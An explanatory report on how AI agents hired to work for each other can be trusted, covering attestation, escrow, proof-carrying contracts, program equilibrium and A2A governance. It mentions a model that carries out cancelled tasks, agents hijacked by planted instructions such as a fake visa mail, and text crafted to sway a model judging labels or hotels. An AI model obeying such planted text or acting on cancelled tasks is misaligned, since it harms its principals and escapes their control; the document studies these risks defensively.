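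In the workplace experiment by Wei and colleagues, a counterpart could have used attestation to confirm that it was dealing with an unaltered copy of Qwen3.5-9B, but not to find out that this model would often carry out cancelled tasks.

Lin and colleagues propose a way to identify the program without trusting a chip maker. Their system, BAID, uses a fingerprint of the agent's code as the agent's identity and records it on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep jointly. B runs its program in software that also produces a zero-knowledge proof that the registered code produced a certain output from certain inputs. A can check the proof in milliseconds without seeing the code. This prevents B from secretly swapping programs, but B could run the registered code and still get 45 of the 400 labels in A's sample wrong.

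### When both agents want to check

B may also want to know about A itself, such as which company operates it and what permissions it has. InterSAGE handles this with a procedure that Zou and colleagues call mutual attestation. Each agent has an identity card that contains its identifier, its public key and an upper limit on what it may ever do. A central registry signs the card after checking the developer's key, a hash of the code, the human operator's login and the environment the agent runs in. A separate program, the kernel, holds the agent's private key and signs on its behalf, so the agent never has access to the key.

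A's kernel begins by looking up both cards and checking that they are genuine, current and unrevoked. It generates a random number that is valid for 60 seconds, signs it and sends it to B's kernel. B's kernel verifies the signature, generates and signs a number of its own, and sends that back for A's kernel to verify. The kernels then issue tokens for a session in which the agents may use only the permissions that both cards contain and B's own policy allows:

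session permissions = B's policy ∩ A's card ∩ B's card

If A's card allows it to read files, use the network and make payments, and B's card allows it to read files, use the network and run code, they share two permissions, reading files and using the network. If B's policy lets new customers only read files, the session allows only reading files. Neither agent can gain a permission it lacks from the other. This is safe, but it could be awkward, since one reason to hire an agent is that it is allowed to do something the customer's own agent is not.

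The registry checks the code's hash when it issues the card. The later exchange is meant to show only that each kernel holds the right key and, despite its name, does not measure running software as in RFC 9334. The steps as listed don't quite show that each kernel holds the right key, because each kernel signs a number it generated itself. Somebody who had recorded B's number and signature in an earlier exchange could replay them to A. In the attestation procedure above, B's server signs a number chosen by the verifier, so its signature cannot be older than the request. Zou and colleagues limit each number to a single use within 60 seconds, but they do not explain how A's kernel would know the age of a number that B's kernel made. Having each kernel sign the other's number would fix this. A full specification may well require that, since the paper is a position paper that leaves detailed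 proofs to later publications.

Zou and colleagues assume that the registry is honest, its main key is safe, the kernels sign only what they should, and the cryptography holds. They do not assume that the agent's reasoning is sound, and their threat model includes an attacker who takes over an agent, for example by planting instructions in what it reads. A hijacked B would therefore pass the exchange, and only the permissions on its card would limit what it could do next.

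### Escrow and a verdict on the work

Signatures, credentials and attestations all concern B, while escrow with an independent check, as in VCAP, concerns the labels. If the batch passes a testing service's check, A has little reason to care whether B used a good model, a bad one or human labelers.

A now has to trust whoever holds the money and whoever gives the verdict. The testing service's signature proves only who gave the verdict. If the service earns 60 euros for the check and B's company loses 400 if the batch fails, B's company could gain from paying the service up to 400 euros for a false pass, several times its fee. The service may stay honest to attract future customers, and A could occasionally pay a second service to repeat part of the work. If the service uses a language model to judge the labels, B could also try to sway the model with text in the files.

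An escrow refund also comes only after B has broken its promise. If A's images were medical scans and B leaked them on Wednesday, a refund on Friday would not make them private again. Preventing such harm requires a check before B acts.

### A proof before every action

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, October 2026) describes a system that makes this check. An agent must attach to each action a mathematical proof that the action keeps to the contract, and software refuses to perform the action without a valid proof. The idea comes from proof-carrying code of the 1990s, in which a program comes with a proof that it is safe. The agent has to find the proof, which can be hard, but the software can easily check it, so the agent doesn't need to be trusted.

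Their main example is a travel contract. A family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The contract has three clauses that must hold at every instant, and a goal that earns the agency its fee:

```
Clauses:  money committed, including fees, is at most 2,000 euros
          the passport goes only to the designated consulate
          every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10
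Goal:     nights 1, 2 and 3 each have a confirmed booking
          the visa is granted
```

The 300-euro fee sits in escrow, separate from the travel budget. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass, the family gets the fee back. No formula can determine whether a hotel is good, so both sides appoint an "expert" when they sign, here a specific model with a specific prompt. It rates hotels from photos and reviews, and its recorded answer counts as the truth.

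The agency's agent works inside the Airlock, a closed environment whose software anyone can inspect. The Airlock holds the passport and the escrow, and the agent can affect the outside world only through the tools the contract lists, which let it request a rating, book a room, download mail, send the passport and claim the fee. Before signing, both parties use remote attestation to confirm that the Airlock runs the published software. This is a better use of attestation than checking B's labelling model, because the Airlock is a program whose behaviour people can analyse.

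When the agent requests a tool, the Airlock works out what the agent has to prove. Ciliberto and colleagues call this statement the obligation. For each tool, the contract includes a model D of the states that a call could lead to, including states halfway through the call and changes that other people cause in the meantime. If C stands for the clauses and v for what the agent can see, the obligation for a call with input i is:

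```
for every active state s that obeys C and looks like v to the agent:
    D(i, s, s′) holds for at least one state s′, and
    C(s′) holds for every state s′ with D(i, s, s′)
```

The agent may not know everything, so its proof has to cover every situation it cannot rule out. There must also be at least one possible outcome. Otherwise, if the model did not cover a call at all, "every outcome obeys the clauses" would be true because there were no outcomes, and the Airlock would let the call through.

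An agent takes time to write a proof, and conditions can change in the meantime. Between calls, the Airlock therefore repeatedly runs a control step, which waits, corrects a problem or closes the contract. An agent can ask for a proof to remain usable for, say, ten control steps, but it must then prove that the call is safe in every state those steps could lead to. If the Airlock has taken twelve steps by the time it accepts the proof, the request lapses.

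#### The travel contract in use

The agency earns a commission from Hotel Belvedere, so its agent tries to book a room there for 260 euros. The hotel has no rating on record, so the statement to prove is false and the Airlock returns an error. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the same 5, because the Airlock keeps the recorded answer. It then tries Hotel Aurora, which gets an 8, and books the first night for 900 euros with a proof that 900 is at most 2,000.

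Next, the agent downloads its mail and finds a message that appears to come from the visa office, with instructions to send the passport to an unfamiliar address. The agent tries to do so, but the Airlock refuses because the address is not the consulate's. The Airlock finds only that the proofs fail, without detecting the conflict of interest or the fraud. It also rejects an early claim for the fee because the visa is still pending. Once the agent has booked all three nights and the consulate has granted the visa, the agent proves the goal and the Airlock pays the 300 euros without asking the family.

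A fixed rule limiting each night to 600 euros would also protect the budget, since the total could not exceed 1,800. But it would forbid spending 900 on the first night and 500 on each of the next two, which comes to 1,900 and is within the budget. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that, given the same models and the same information, no safe rule can allow a call whose obligation is false, so the obligation is the most permissive safe rule. The agent has to supply the proof because, for some contracts, no program could decide every obligation by itself.

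A record of 900 euros is useful only if the hotel cannot charge 950. The Airlock therefore enters the 900 in its ledger before it requests, for example, a single-use card with that limit from the payment provider. If the provider enforces its limits, charges never exceed card limits, and card limits never exceed ledger entries, which total at most 2,000 euros. If the provider allows charges up to 5 per cent over the limit, the Airlock has to enter 945.

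#### What the theorems guarantee

Ciliberto and colleagues prove their results from seven assumptions and also supply proofs for Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics.

| Assumption | In the travel contract | What could happen if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A1: sound checking | The proof checker accepts only true statements | A false proof gets a forbidden call through |
| A2: coverage | The model of "book" includes everything that can really happen during a booking | A fee missing from the model breaks the budget |
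| A3: start and control | The contract starts within its clauses, and the control step keeps it there | A clause fails while the agent is writing a proof |
| A4: execution | The Airlock follows its published procedure | The Airlock checks one call and runs another |
| A5: fidelity | The records describe the world correctly | The records show a room that the hotel is not holding |
| A6: adequacy | The clauses and goal capture the protection and result that the parties specified | The agent obeys every clause and the family is still worse off |
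| A7: isolation | The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent pays from the account directly |

Theorem 1, which uses A1 to A4, states that the clauses hold at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever the agent requests or submits as proof. The argument is that the contract starts in a state that obeys the clauses, and each later operation, whether a call by the agent or a control step, begins in such a state and stays within the clauses throughout.

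According to Theorem 2, a standard contract ends in at most one of three ways: it never starts because its starting conditions don't hold, it pays out after a proof of the goal, or the control step closes it for an agreed reason such as the deadline. Theorem 3 adds A5 and A6 and extends the guarantee from the Airlock's records to the world. Theorem 5 adds A7 and extends these results to every agent, including a hostile one. If the contract has a deadline, Theorem 5 also ensures that payment or closure begins by then.

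The main attraction of the approach is that none of the seven assumptions requires the agent to be honest or competent. The clauses no longer depend on what language models will do, which is the hardest thing for A to establish by attestation. Whether the family gets a trip still depends on it, because an agent that cannot find proofs gets nothing done.

#### Limits

The clauses may not match what the parties meant. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but does not require their dates to match. Similarly, the travel contract's goal does not require the three hotels to be in the same city. The researchers suggest that AI systems could search for such cases before anyone signs, but have not tested this.

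The expert is also a weak point, because a hotel could write its description to get a higher rating from the model. Recording the answer stops the agent from asking repeatedly until it gets a more favorable one, but the answer can still be wrong. An agent that sends its observations to an outside company's model reveals them to that company, even if every tool call carries a proof.

The theorems guarantee that nothing forbidden happens, but useful actions can still fail. A proof may exist but take too long to find, and a bank may fail to complete a payment that the Airlock has authorised. Ciliberto and colleagues describe how to measure whether agents find proofs in time and without using too many resources, but they report no such measurements. Their results cover only one agent under one contract. They leave to a second paper the cases of several agents sharing resources and of subcontracts,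 such as the one B might give to C.

For the image job, such a contract would fix VCAP's worst gap. If B stopped responding, the Airlock would start A's refund by the Friday deadline without waiting for a delivery. But no formula defines a correct label, so the contract would need an expert, presumably the testing service. B would then have to prove that the service had recorded a pass. The proof would tie the payment to the service's verdict, but A would have to trust that verdict as much as before.

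### Where the trust ends

The family has to trust the attestation that identifies the Airlock, but it does not have to trust the agency. Birkholz and colleagues explain that a relying party keeps a store of "trust anchors", mostly the public keys of verifiers it accepts. The verifier has its own store, with the keys of manufacturers it accepts. The manufacturer must protect the equipment that puts attestation keys into its devices. It often does this with other keys, which somebody also had to install securely, so the protection depends partly on physical security at the factory.

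Each of these parties could vouch for something false or refuse to vouch for something true. A verifier's operator decides which hashes count as good, so it could shut out B's honest program by leaving the latest version off the list. The InterSAGE registry could revoke B's card, which would also invalidate the cards of every agent B had created. A credential issuer could withdraw its statement about B's accuracy. If most customers insist on the same registry or verifier, its operator decides who can do business.

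The web has worked this way for decades. A certificate authority is an organisation that vouches that a key belongs to a particular web address. Browsers and operating systems come with lists of the authorities they accept, and a few companies, chiefly Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla, decide which authorities are listed. If a website's certificate comes from any other authority, the browser shows visitors a security warning.

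In 2011, intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued hundreds of false certificates. Attackers used one for Google's sites to spy on people in Iran, who had never chosen to trust DigiNotar. Once the fraud came to light, the browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities within days, and it went bankrupt within weeks. The Dutch government had to replace the certificates on many of its websites. The browser makers could remove DigiNotar without a court order or a standards body's vote because their software checked the certificates.

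Whoever supplies A's list of trusted keys, such as the maker of A's software, a marketplace or a payment network, would have similar power over B. Most web users have never changed the list they were given, and many small companies would probably leave their agents' lists alone too. The comparison isn't perfect, since a company that buys through agents can edit its list more easily than someone browsing at home. Birkholz and colleagues also describe owners who vouch only for their own devices.

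### When the host owns the hardware

Removing a bad key helps only after someone notices the misuse. In 2025, several research teams showed that a person with physical access to a server could fit an inexpensive device between its processor and its memory and obtain secrets the hardware was meant to protect, in some cases including attestation keys. Chip makers had largely excluded these from the attacks they promised to prevent, and Birkholz and colleagues had already warned that physical possession of a device makes several attacks possible.

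An attacker who steals an attestation key can sign evidence that any program is running, and a verifier cannot distinguish it from genuine evidence until the manufacturer revokes the key. This matters most when the party being checked owns the machine. B's server may well be in the office of B's company. Attestation from that server still guards against outsiders who break in over the network, but it gives A much less protection against B's company.

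The same problem weakens an appealing claim about proof-carrying contracts. Ciliberto and colleagues write that anyone may host an Airlock, because the parties check what runs and not who runs it. That holds only if the hardware's owner cannot extract its attestation key. If the travel agency hosted the Airlock and had extracted the key, it could run an altered version that paid out the escrow without any proof. The family would do better to insist on a host with no stake in the trip, and to accept attestation only from machines that this host keeps physically secure.

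The sums involved also affect the risk. Few people would take a server apart to steal one 300-euro fee. But an attacker can reuse a stolen key, and a machine that handles 1,000 such contracts at once holds 300,000 euros in escrow.

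## Why both agents must use the same representation

Suppose all the keys are safe, and A and B can each read the program the other is running. Each can then make a promise that depends on the other's, such as "I cooperate if you do". But A's program has to recognise B's promise, and programmers can write the same promise in very different ways.

### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied games in which each player hands in a program instead of choosing an action. A computer gives every program the text of the others and runs them all. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one per player, such that no player can gain by switching to a different program alone. His example for the prisoner's dilemma is very short:

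```
if the other program's text equals mine: cooperate
otherwise: defect
```

With the payoffs used earlier, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If A and B both submit this program, the texts match and each gets 3. If B's company submits anything else, the texts differ and A's program defects, so B gets at most 1. Cooperation is therefore stable even though the two play only once and nobody has a reputation to protect. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) points out that McAfee and Howard had each described the same program in the 1980s.

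Tennenholtz also proved that if the players' independent strategies, which may involve chance, give each player at least its guaranteed minimum, then some program equilibrium produces the same outcome. A player's guaranteed minimum is the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it makes its best reply. In the equilibrium, all players submit the same text, which lists each player's strategy and a punishment for each possible deviator. If all the texts match, each program plays its owner's strategy. If one player's text differs, the other programs hold that player to its minimum.

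The guaranteed minimum in the prisoner's dilemma is 1, so the theorem also covers some lopsided deals. Suppose the common text makes A always cooperate and B cooperate half the time. A gets 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5 and B gets 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 5 = 4. A would rather have 3, but if it changed its program it would get at most 1. The theorem also covers a cartel's prices. It shows which deals are possible but doesn't predict which one the players will reach.

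It also assumes that the players write in an "agreed-upon" programming language. Tennenholtz handles syntax errors by assuming that a player who submits a faulty program gets a very bad payoff. The players also need exactly the same text, which they must somehow find before the game begins.

### One character's difference

Critch (2016) notes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that cooperation is fragile when programs cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. If somebody adds a comment to one copy, the two copies defect on each other, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does.

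Suppose a share q of all agents uses text X, the rest use text Y, and agents meet at random. Users of X get 3 when they meet each other and 1 otherwise, so they can expect

3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q

At q = 0.8, users of X can expect 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.6, while users of Y can expect only 3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.4. Neither text is better, so the gap of 1.2 comes entirely from how many others use each one (its installed base). The average across all users is 2.36, compared with 3 if everyone used the same text.

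Commercial formats have a similar problem. Under PACT, if A's copy of the acceptance test has "95%" where B's has "0.95", the hashes differ and there is no contract. A2A's canonical form removes accidental differences in spacing, but not differences in how a number is written. Unlike Tennenholtz's players, real agents can talk, find the discrepancy and try again.

Ciliberto and colleagues avoid the comparison by having both sides sign one formal contract. Each agent's owner can then choose any model and any tool for finding proofs, but the agents still need a common language for the contract.

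Another remedy is to accept near matches. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), a program receives only a number measuring how similar the other program is to it, and may cooperate if they are similar enough.

### Cooperation by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced the comparison of texts with a search for a proof. Its program cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Differences in comments and layout no longer matter. Because a sound proof system proves only true statements, the program never cooperates with a defector and so can't be exploited.

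Two such programs seem to be stuck in a circle. A's cooperates only if it can prove that B's will, and B's cooperates only if it can prove that A's will. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, gets them out. It states that if a system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can prove P itself. Let P be "both programs cooperate":

1. Suppose P has a proof.
2. Each program would then find a proof that the other cooperates, and would cooperate. P would be true.
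3. The proof system can verify this reasoning, so it can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, it can prove P.
5. Each program therefore finds its proof and cooperates.

No computer could run this program as it stands, because no algorithm can decide for every statement whether a proof exists. Critch limited the search to proofs below a certain length and showed that two copies still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, have since proved this in Lean. The argument shows that a high enough limit exists but doesn't give its value. Duclaux and colleagues describe the search itself as computationally impractical, and they worked out what the programs would do without running them.

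They also settled an open problem that shows how much the wording of a promise matters. The problem is what happens when a cautious program, "defect unless I can prove that you cooperate", meets a trusting one, "cooperate unless I can prove that you defect". The cautious program defects and gets 5, while the trusting one cooperates and gets 0, even though both sound like ways of rewarding cooperation. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns either program into the other, and the proof system treats the two words alike, so the programs must take opposite actions. The cautious program never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

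Experts have also misread a one-line rule. Critch and two colleagues wrote that a program following the rule "defect if I can prove that my cooperation implies your defection" would cooperate with one that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a high enough search limit, it defects against every opponent. If the program defects, the statement "if I cooperate, you defect" is true simply because its first half is false. A proof of the statement would make the program defect, and so make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore be proved. Commercial terms are much longer, so two companies that agree on a text may still be wrong about what they have agreed to.

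### Cooperation by simulation

Proofs are also a poor fit for language models. If the other program is a large neural network, it may be impossible to prove anything about its output, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed running the other program instead:

```
with probability ε: cooperate
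otherwise: run the other program against me and copy its action
```

Without the first line, two copies would simulate each other forever. If ε is 0.1, each level of simulation has a one in ten chance of stopping with "cooperate", so the chain ends after ten levels on average. Each level above copies that move, so both programs cooperate. Against this program, one that always defects gets 5 one time in ten and 1 otherwise, or 1.4 on average, which is less than it would get by cooperating. Oesterheld likens the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

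ε can't be too high. In Oesterheld's later note, a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5, so constant defection yields 4ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 3ε, which exceeds 3 when ε is above 2/3.

This method works only if A can run B's program, and B's company may not want to hand it over. Cooper and colleagues add that the method does not generally work with three or more players, and that with two it reaches only a limited range of equilibria.

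### Which of these programs cooperate with each other

By 2022, researchers had several ways of writing "I cooperate if you do". Oesterheld's note examines whether they work together.

| Program | When it cooperates |
|---|---|
| Text-matching | The other program's text is identical to its own |
| Proof-based | It can prove that the other cooperates with it |
| Implication-based | It can prove that if it cooperates, the other will too |
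| PrudentBot | It can prove that the other cooperates with it, and that the other defects against a constant defector with probability at least θ |
| Simulating | With probability ε in any case; otherwise it copies what the other does in a simulation |

The text-matching program defects against all the others. The other four cooperate with one another if θ is at most 1 − ε. PrudentBot's extra condition lets it exploit programs that cooperate with everyone. The simulating program falls slightly short of that condition, because it cooperates even with a constant defector a fraction ε of the time. If ε is 0.1 and θ is 0.9, PrudentBot and the simulating program cooperate and get 3 each. If θ is 0.95, PrudentBot defects. With the payoffs used here, it then gets 1.4 on average and the simulating program gets 0.9. The companies could lose most of the gains from trade because their programmers chose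 parameters that put θ just 0.05 above 1 − ε.

Oesterheld finds the result reassuring, and it is for this game, because two companies could choose quite different methods without consulting each other and still cooperate. But the note covers only two players and one game, and it mostly leaves out limits on proof length.

Those limits matter most for PrudentBot. Before it cooperates with a proof-based program, it has to prove that the program's own proof search would fail against a program that always defects. That proof may be longer than PrudentBot's search limit allows. Duclaux and colleagues trace this difficulty to an open problem in logic about how long a proof system's proof must be to show that the system can't derive a contradiction within a given length. If the proofs PrudentBot needs fit within its limit, it cooperates with the proof-based program, the implication-based program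 and a copy of itself. Otherwise, all of these pairs end in mutual defection.

### Seeing only part of the other program

Companies rarely show each other all their code. To find out how much an agent needs to see, Duclaux and colleagues gave each of eight programs only a belief about which of the eight it was facing. They measured transparency from 0, where the belief contains no information about the opponent, to 1, where it identifies the opponent exactly. A program with a caution level of 0.8 cooperates only if it is at least 80 per cent sure that its opponent is one it would cooperate with.

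When the beliefs were based on how programs behaved and the caution level was 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation became stable, and every simulated population reached it. With a caution level of 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough, while programs that demanded certainty needed full transparency. These thresholds depend on the eight programs and on how the open problem about proof lengths is resolved. But the sharp jump suggests that a small change in what a format discloses could sometimes have a large effect on cooperation.

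What A sees must also be connected to what B does. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both players can change their programs' actions without changing what the other observes, the stable outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. B's server could come close to this situation if its attested program only forwards requests to another company's model, because B's company could then switch models without changing the hash.

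### How well language models read code

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models can read such programs directly, without a formal proof. The researchers asked models whether each of 239 Python strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers had removed the comments and disguised the class names, and 84 per cent when they had replaced all the names with random strings. Mistral Small got 40 per cent of the original programs right when it answered at once and 80 per cent when it reasoned step by step.

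If A and B each judged the other's program with 88 per cent accuracy and made independent mistakes, both would be right about 77 per cent of the time. Newer models would presumably do better on this test, but a strategy for a ten-round game is far simpler than an agent that labels images and negotiates the price.

In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each program could read its opponent's current code while playing ten rounds. Both models then saw the results and each other's code, and wrote new programs. Each run repeated this cycle ten times, and the researchers did ten runs for every pairing of three instructions: to maximise the payoff, to do so without deception or exploitation, and to deceive where it helped.

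The programs used the opponent's code most in the first cycle and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler and turned into variants of tit for tat. The models still adapted to each other, but only between cycles, when they rewrote their programs. Models instructed to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated a population in which successful types spread, it could settle on either the honest or the deceptive type. In a more complicated game where players collect coins on a grid, the plain payoff maximisers took over.

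This suggests that a shared history can replace much of the code-reading. If A has hired B ten times, A can respond to what B did, but on the first deal A needs a promise it can read. The experiment also used a game whose best-known strategies are common in the models' training data, which probably made it easier for them to converge on tit for tat.

### When each side prefers a different format

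In the prisoner's dilemma, both sides prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and the difficulty is getting there. Formats can also favour one side. Suppose A prefers a format X that, like VCAP, pays the seller only after a check, and B prefers a format Y that, like PACT, pays on delivery. Each still prefers the other's format to no common format at all. The payoffs, with A's first, might be:

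| | B uses X | B uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses X** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **A uses Y** | 1, 1 | 2, 4 |

Both using X is stable, and so is both using Y. There is a third equilibrium, in which each side chooses at random. Let p be the probability that A picks X. Then B can expect

- from X: 2p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + p
- from Y: 1p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3p

B is willing to choose at random only if X and Y give it the same expected payoff, which happens when A picks X with probability p = 3/4. By the same calculation, B picks Y with probability 3/4. Both use X with probability 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16, and both use Y with the same probability, so they match only 3/8 of the time. Each agent's expected payoff is 1 + 3/4 = 1.75, which is less than the 2 that either would get by giving in to the other's preference.

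Letting the agents read each other's programs doesn't solve this. The guaranteed minimum here is also 1.75, so Tennenholtz's theorem allows both the outcome that favours A and the one that favours B. If A's program accepts only X and B's accepts only Y, the agents get 1 each, even if they can read each other's programs perfectly. A coin toss that both accept would give each agent 3 on average, but they would have to agree on how to toss the coin.

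*Safe Pareto Improvements* (2024) treats such miscoordination as a central problem of bargaining, including negotiations over climate change and nuclear proliferation, and looks for ways to make it less harmful.

Two agents can fail to reach a deal even when neither is greedy. Suppose the labels are worth 500 euros to A's company and cost B's company 380 to produce. A's agent considers the going rate of 400 fair. B's agent thinks the companies should split the gain of 120 equally, which makes the fair price 440. If both agents refuse prices they consider unfair, there is no deal and the 120 euros are lost. Both rules are reasonable, and A and B could read each other's rule and still have no reason to drop their own.

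Some evidence suggests that models differ in this way. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 25 models from seven developers played 38 games. One was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50 per cent of the sum, while OpenAI's newest models in the study offered less. In a game where both players name the share they want, Anthropic's models asked for 32 to 41 per cent and OpenAI's newest asked for more.

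### Focal points and defaults

People often coordinate without talking. Suppose two people each have to name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if they match. If they chose at random, they would match 1 time in 100. Yet people often succeed, because many pick 1, 50 or 100. Such options, which Schelling called focal points, stand out, and each person expects the other to notice this too. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) adds that players with different ideas of what stands out may have no focal point in common.

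A published default can serve as a focal point for formats. In the example with X and Y, suppose a software company ships its agents with X already selected. If B believes A will use X with probability p, B does better with X when 1 + p is greater than 4 − 3p, which means p must be above 3/4. A does better with X if it believes B will use X with a probability above 1/4.

Once enough agents keep the default, B's best choice is to follow it, even though B would have preferred Y. B gets 2 by following, compared with the 1.75 it could expect from choosing at random, so it has no reason to resist on its own. A gets 4, which B would have received if the company had selected Y. Whoever publishes the default can therefore decide which side gets the better deal without forcing anyone, and both sides still do better than they would with no default.

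### How language models converge without talking

Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 language models questions from two earlier experiments on people, one in Amsterdam and one in Nottingham. Each experiment had about 50 participants and 14 multiple-choice questions. The models answered each question 90 times, with the options in three different orders. Aharon and colleagues then measured the chance that two randomly chosen players give the same answer. If eight of ten players pick X and two pick Y, that chance is (8 × 7 + 2 × 1) / (10 × 9), or about 64 per cent.

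When told only to pick an answer, the models matched one another more often than people did. When told to coordinate with an unknown partner, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. People relied more on cultural associations, while the models relied more on cues such as whether an option was in the middle. Asking the models for the answer most culturally relevant to humans raised their performance to the human level or above.

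Models from the same family matched considerably more often than models from different families. If the same is true of formats, two agents built on one company's models might settle on a format more easily than agents built on rival companies' models, even if nobody planned it.

Aharon and colleagues also tried a game with opposed interests. Two players on a board each decide, without talking, who should get each disk. If they agree, the chosen player receives the disk's value, and if they disagree, both lose 20 per cent of it. The researchers paired two sizes of the model GPT-oss with recorded human choices. The smaller model averaged 28.5 points and its human partners 18.8. The larger model also averaged 28.5, but its partners averaged 32.0 because it contested fewer disks. Instructing both models to be greedy lowered their scores, to 25.3 for the smaller and 27.3 for the larger.

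Affonso's results fit with this. The 25 models were fairly similar in coordination games, with scores between 0.62 and 0.85. In prisoner's dilemma games, where an agent must rely on the other side's goodwill, cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Cooperation also changed between versions, falling from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3 per cent for GPT-5 Mini among OpenAI's small models, and rising from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent among Google's Flash models. The developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently again. If B's company changes its model, what A has learned about B's habits may no longer apply, but the terms of a commitment in a format both sides can read stay the same.

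More reasoning did not help the models coordinate. Aharon and colleagues found that GPT-oss-120B, set to reason at length, often produced elaborate arguments and then chose the first option on the list. Because the lists were shuffled, this was a poor way to find a match. But two agents reading the same published list of formats would see the same order, so this habit would lead both to choose whichever format the publisher listed first.

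## Which organisations write and change the formats

A committee of eight companies controls A2A. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association, is turning AP2 and Verifiable Intent into payment standards, and the card networks are drafting another layer through EMVCo, a company they own. None of these bodies can require companies to use its format. Governments sometimes can, but so far they have mostly let industry write the formats.

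### Who decides what goes into A2A

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, set up the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. The new foundation began with three contributions (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Anthropic gave the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data. The payments company Block gave goose, a program for running agents, and OpenAI gave AGENTS.md, a format for instructions to coding agents. Google launched the A2A protocol in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June. A2A moved into the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026, when the foundation had more than 250 members, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*.

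Seats on the Agentic AI Foundation's governing board depend on what a member pays. Platinum members pay 350,000 dollars a year for a guaranteed seat, and all eight Platinum places are taken. Gold members pay 200,000 dollars and elect a shared representative. Silver members pay between 5,000 and 75,000 dollars, depending on how many people they employ, and must also belong to the Linux Foundation. A labelling company with 40 employees would pay 10,000 dollars for both memberships. Universities, non-profits and government agencies can join for free but cannot vote.

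By May 2026 the foundation had announced 40 Gold members. At list price, they would together pay 8 million dollars a year for one seat, while the Platinum members pay 2.8 million for eight seats.

The Agentic AI Foundation's board appoints a technical committee with one person from each Platinum company. Under the foundation's rules, to join, a project needs votes from more than half the committee (at least five of eight) and then the board's approval. Neither the project nor its authors have to be members.

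Changes to A2A itself go through its steering committee. As of March 2026, the A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Governance* lets eight companies each appoint one employee to the committee and replace that person at will. Seven of them were founding organisations. The eighth, IBM, merged its rival protocol into A2A in August 2025, which suggests that such a merger is one way to get a seat.

The committee aims for consensus, but it can vote. Four members make a quorum and a majority of those present decides, so three companies could change A2A if only four members attend. An electronic vote needs five. Other people may propose changes and contribute text or code. Agentic AI Foundation's *Agent2Agent (A2A)* reports 1,289 contributors from 262 organisations. Only the committee can promote a contributor to maintainer, who has permission to edit the project's files.

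These eight seats were meant for a "startup phase". The companies on the committee are supposed to choose a permanent arrangement, and they could hold elections or keep the present seats. The new arrangement is due to take effect 18 months after the project began, which would be December 2026 if the project is dated from Google's donation, though the committee may pick another date.

A2A uses the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy and change it for free. Contributors also license any of their patents that their contributions would infringe. Anyone who sues claiming that the licensed work infringes a patent loses this patent licence. A company that sits on the committee but contributes nothing grants no patent licence. It is less clear how far the licence protects a program that B's company writes from scratch by following the specification.

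### How neutral the foundation is

In Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), the foundation argues that A2A's partners include direct competitors, and that they stay together only because no single participant is in control. The seats in mid-2026 bear this out, as far as single companies go:

| Company | Foundation's board | Foundation's technical committee | A2A's steering committee |
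|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Chair | Member | Member |
| Google | Treasurer | Member | Member |
| Microsoft | Member | Co-chair | Member |
| Anthropic | Member | Chair | None |
| OpenAI | Member | Member | None |
| Bloomberg, Cloudflare | Member | Member | None |
| Block | None listed | Member | None |
| Shopify | Gold representative | None | None |
| Cisco, IBM, Salesforce, SAP, ServiceNow | None | None | Member |

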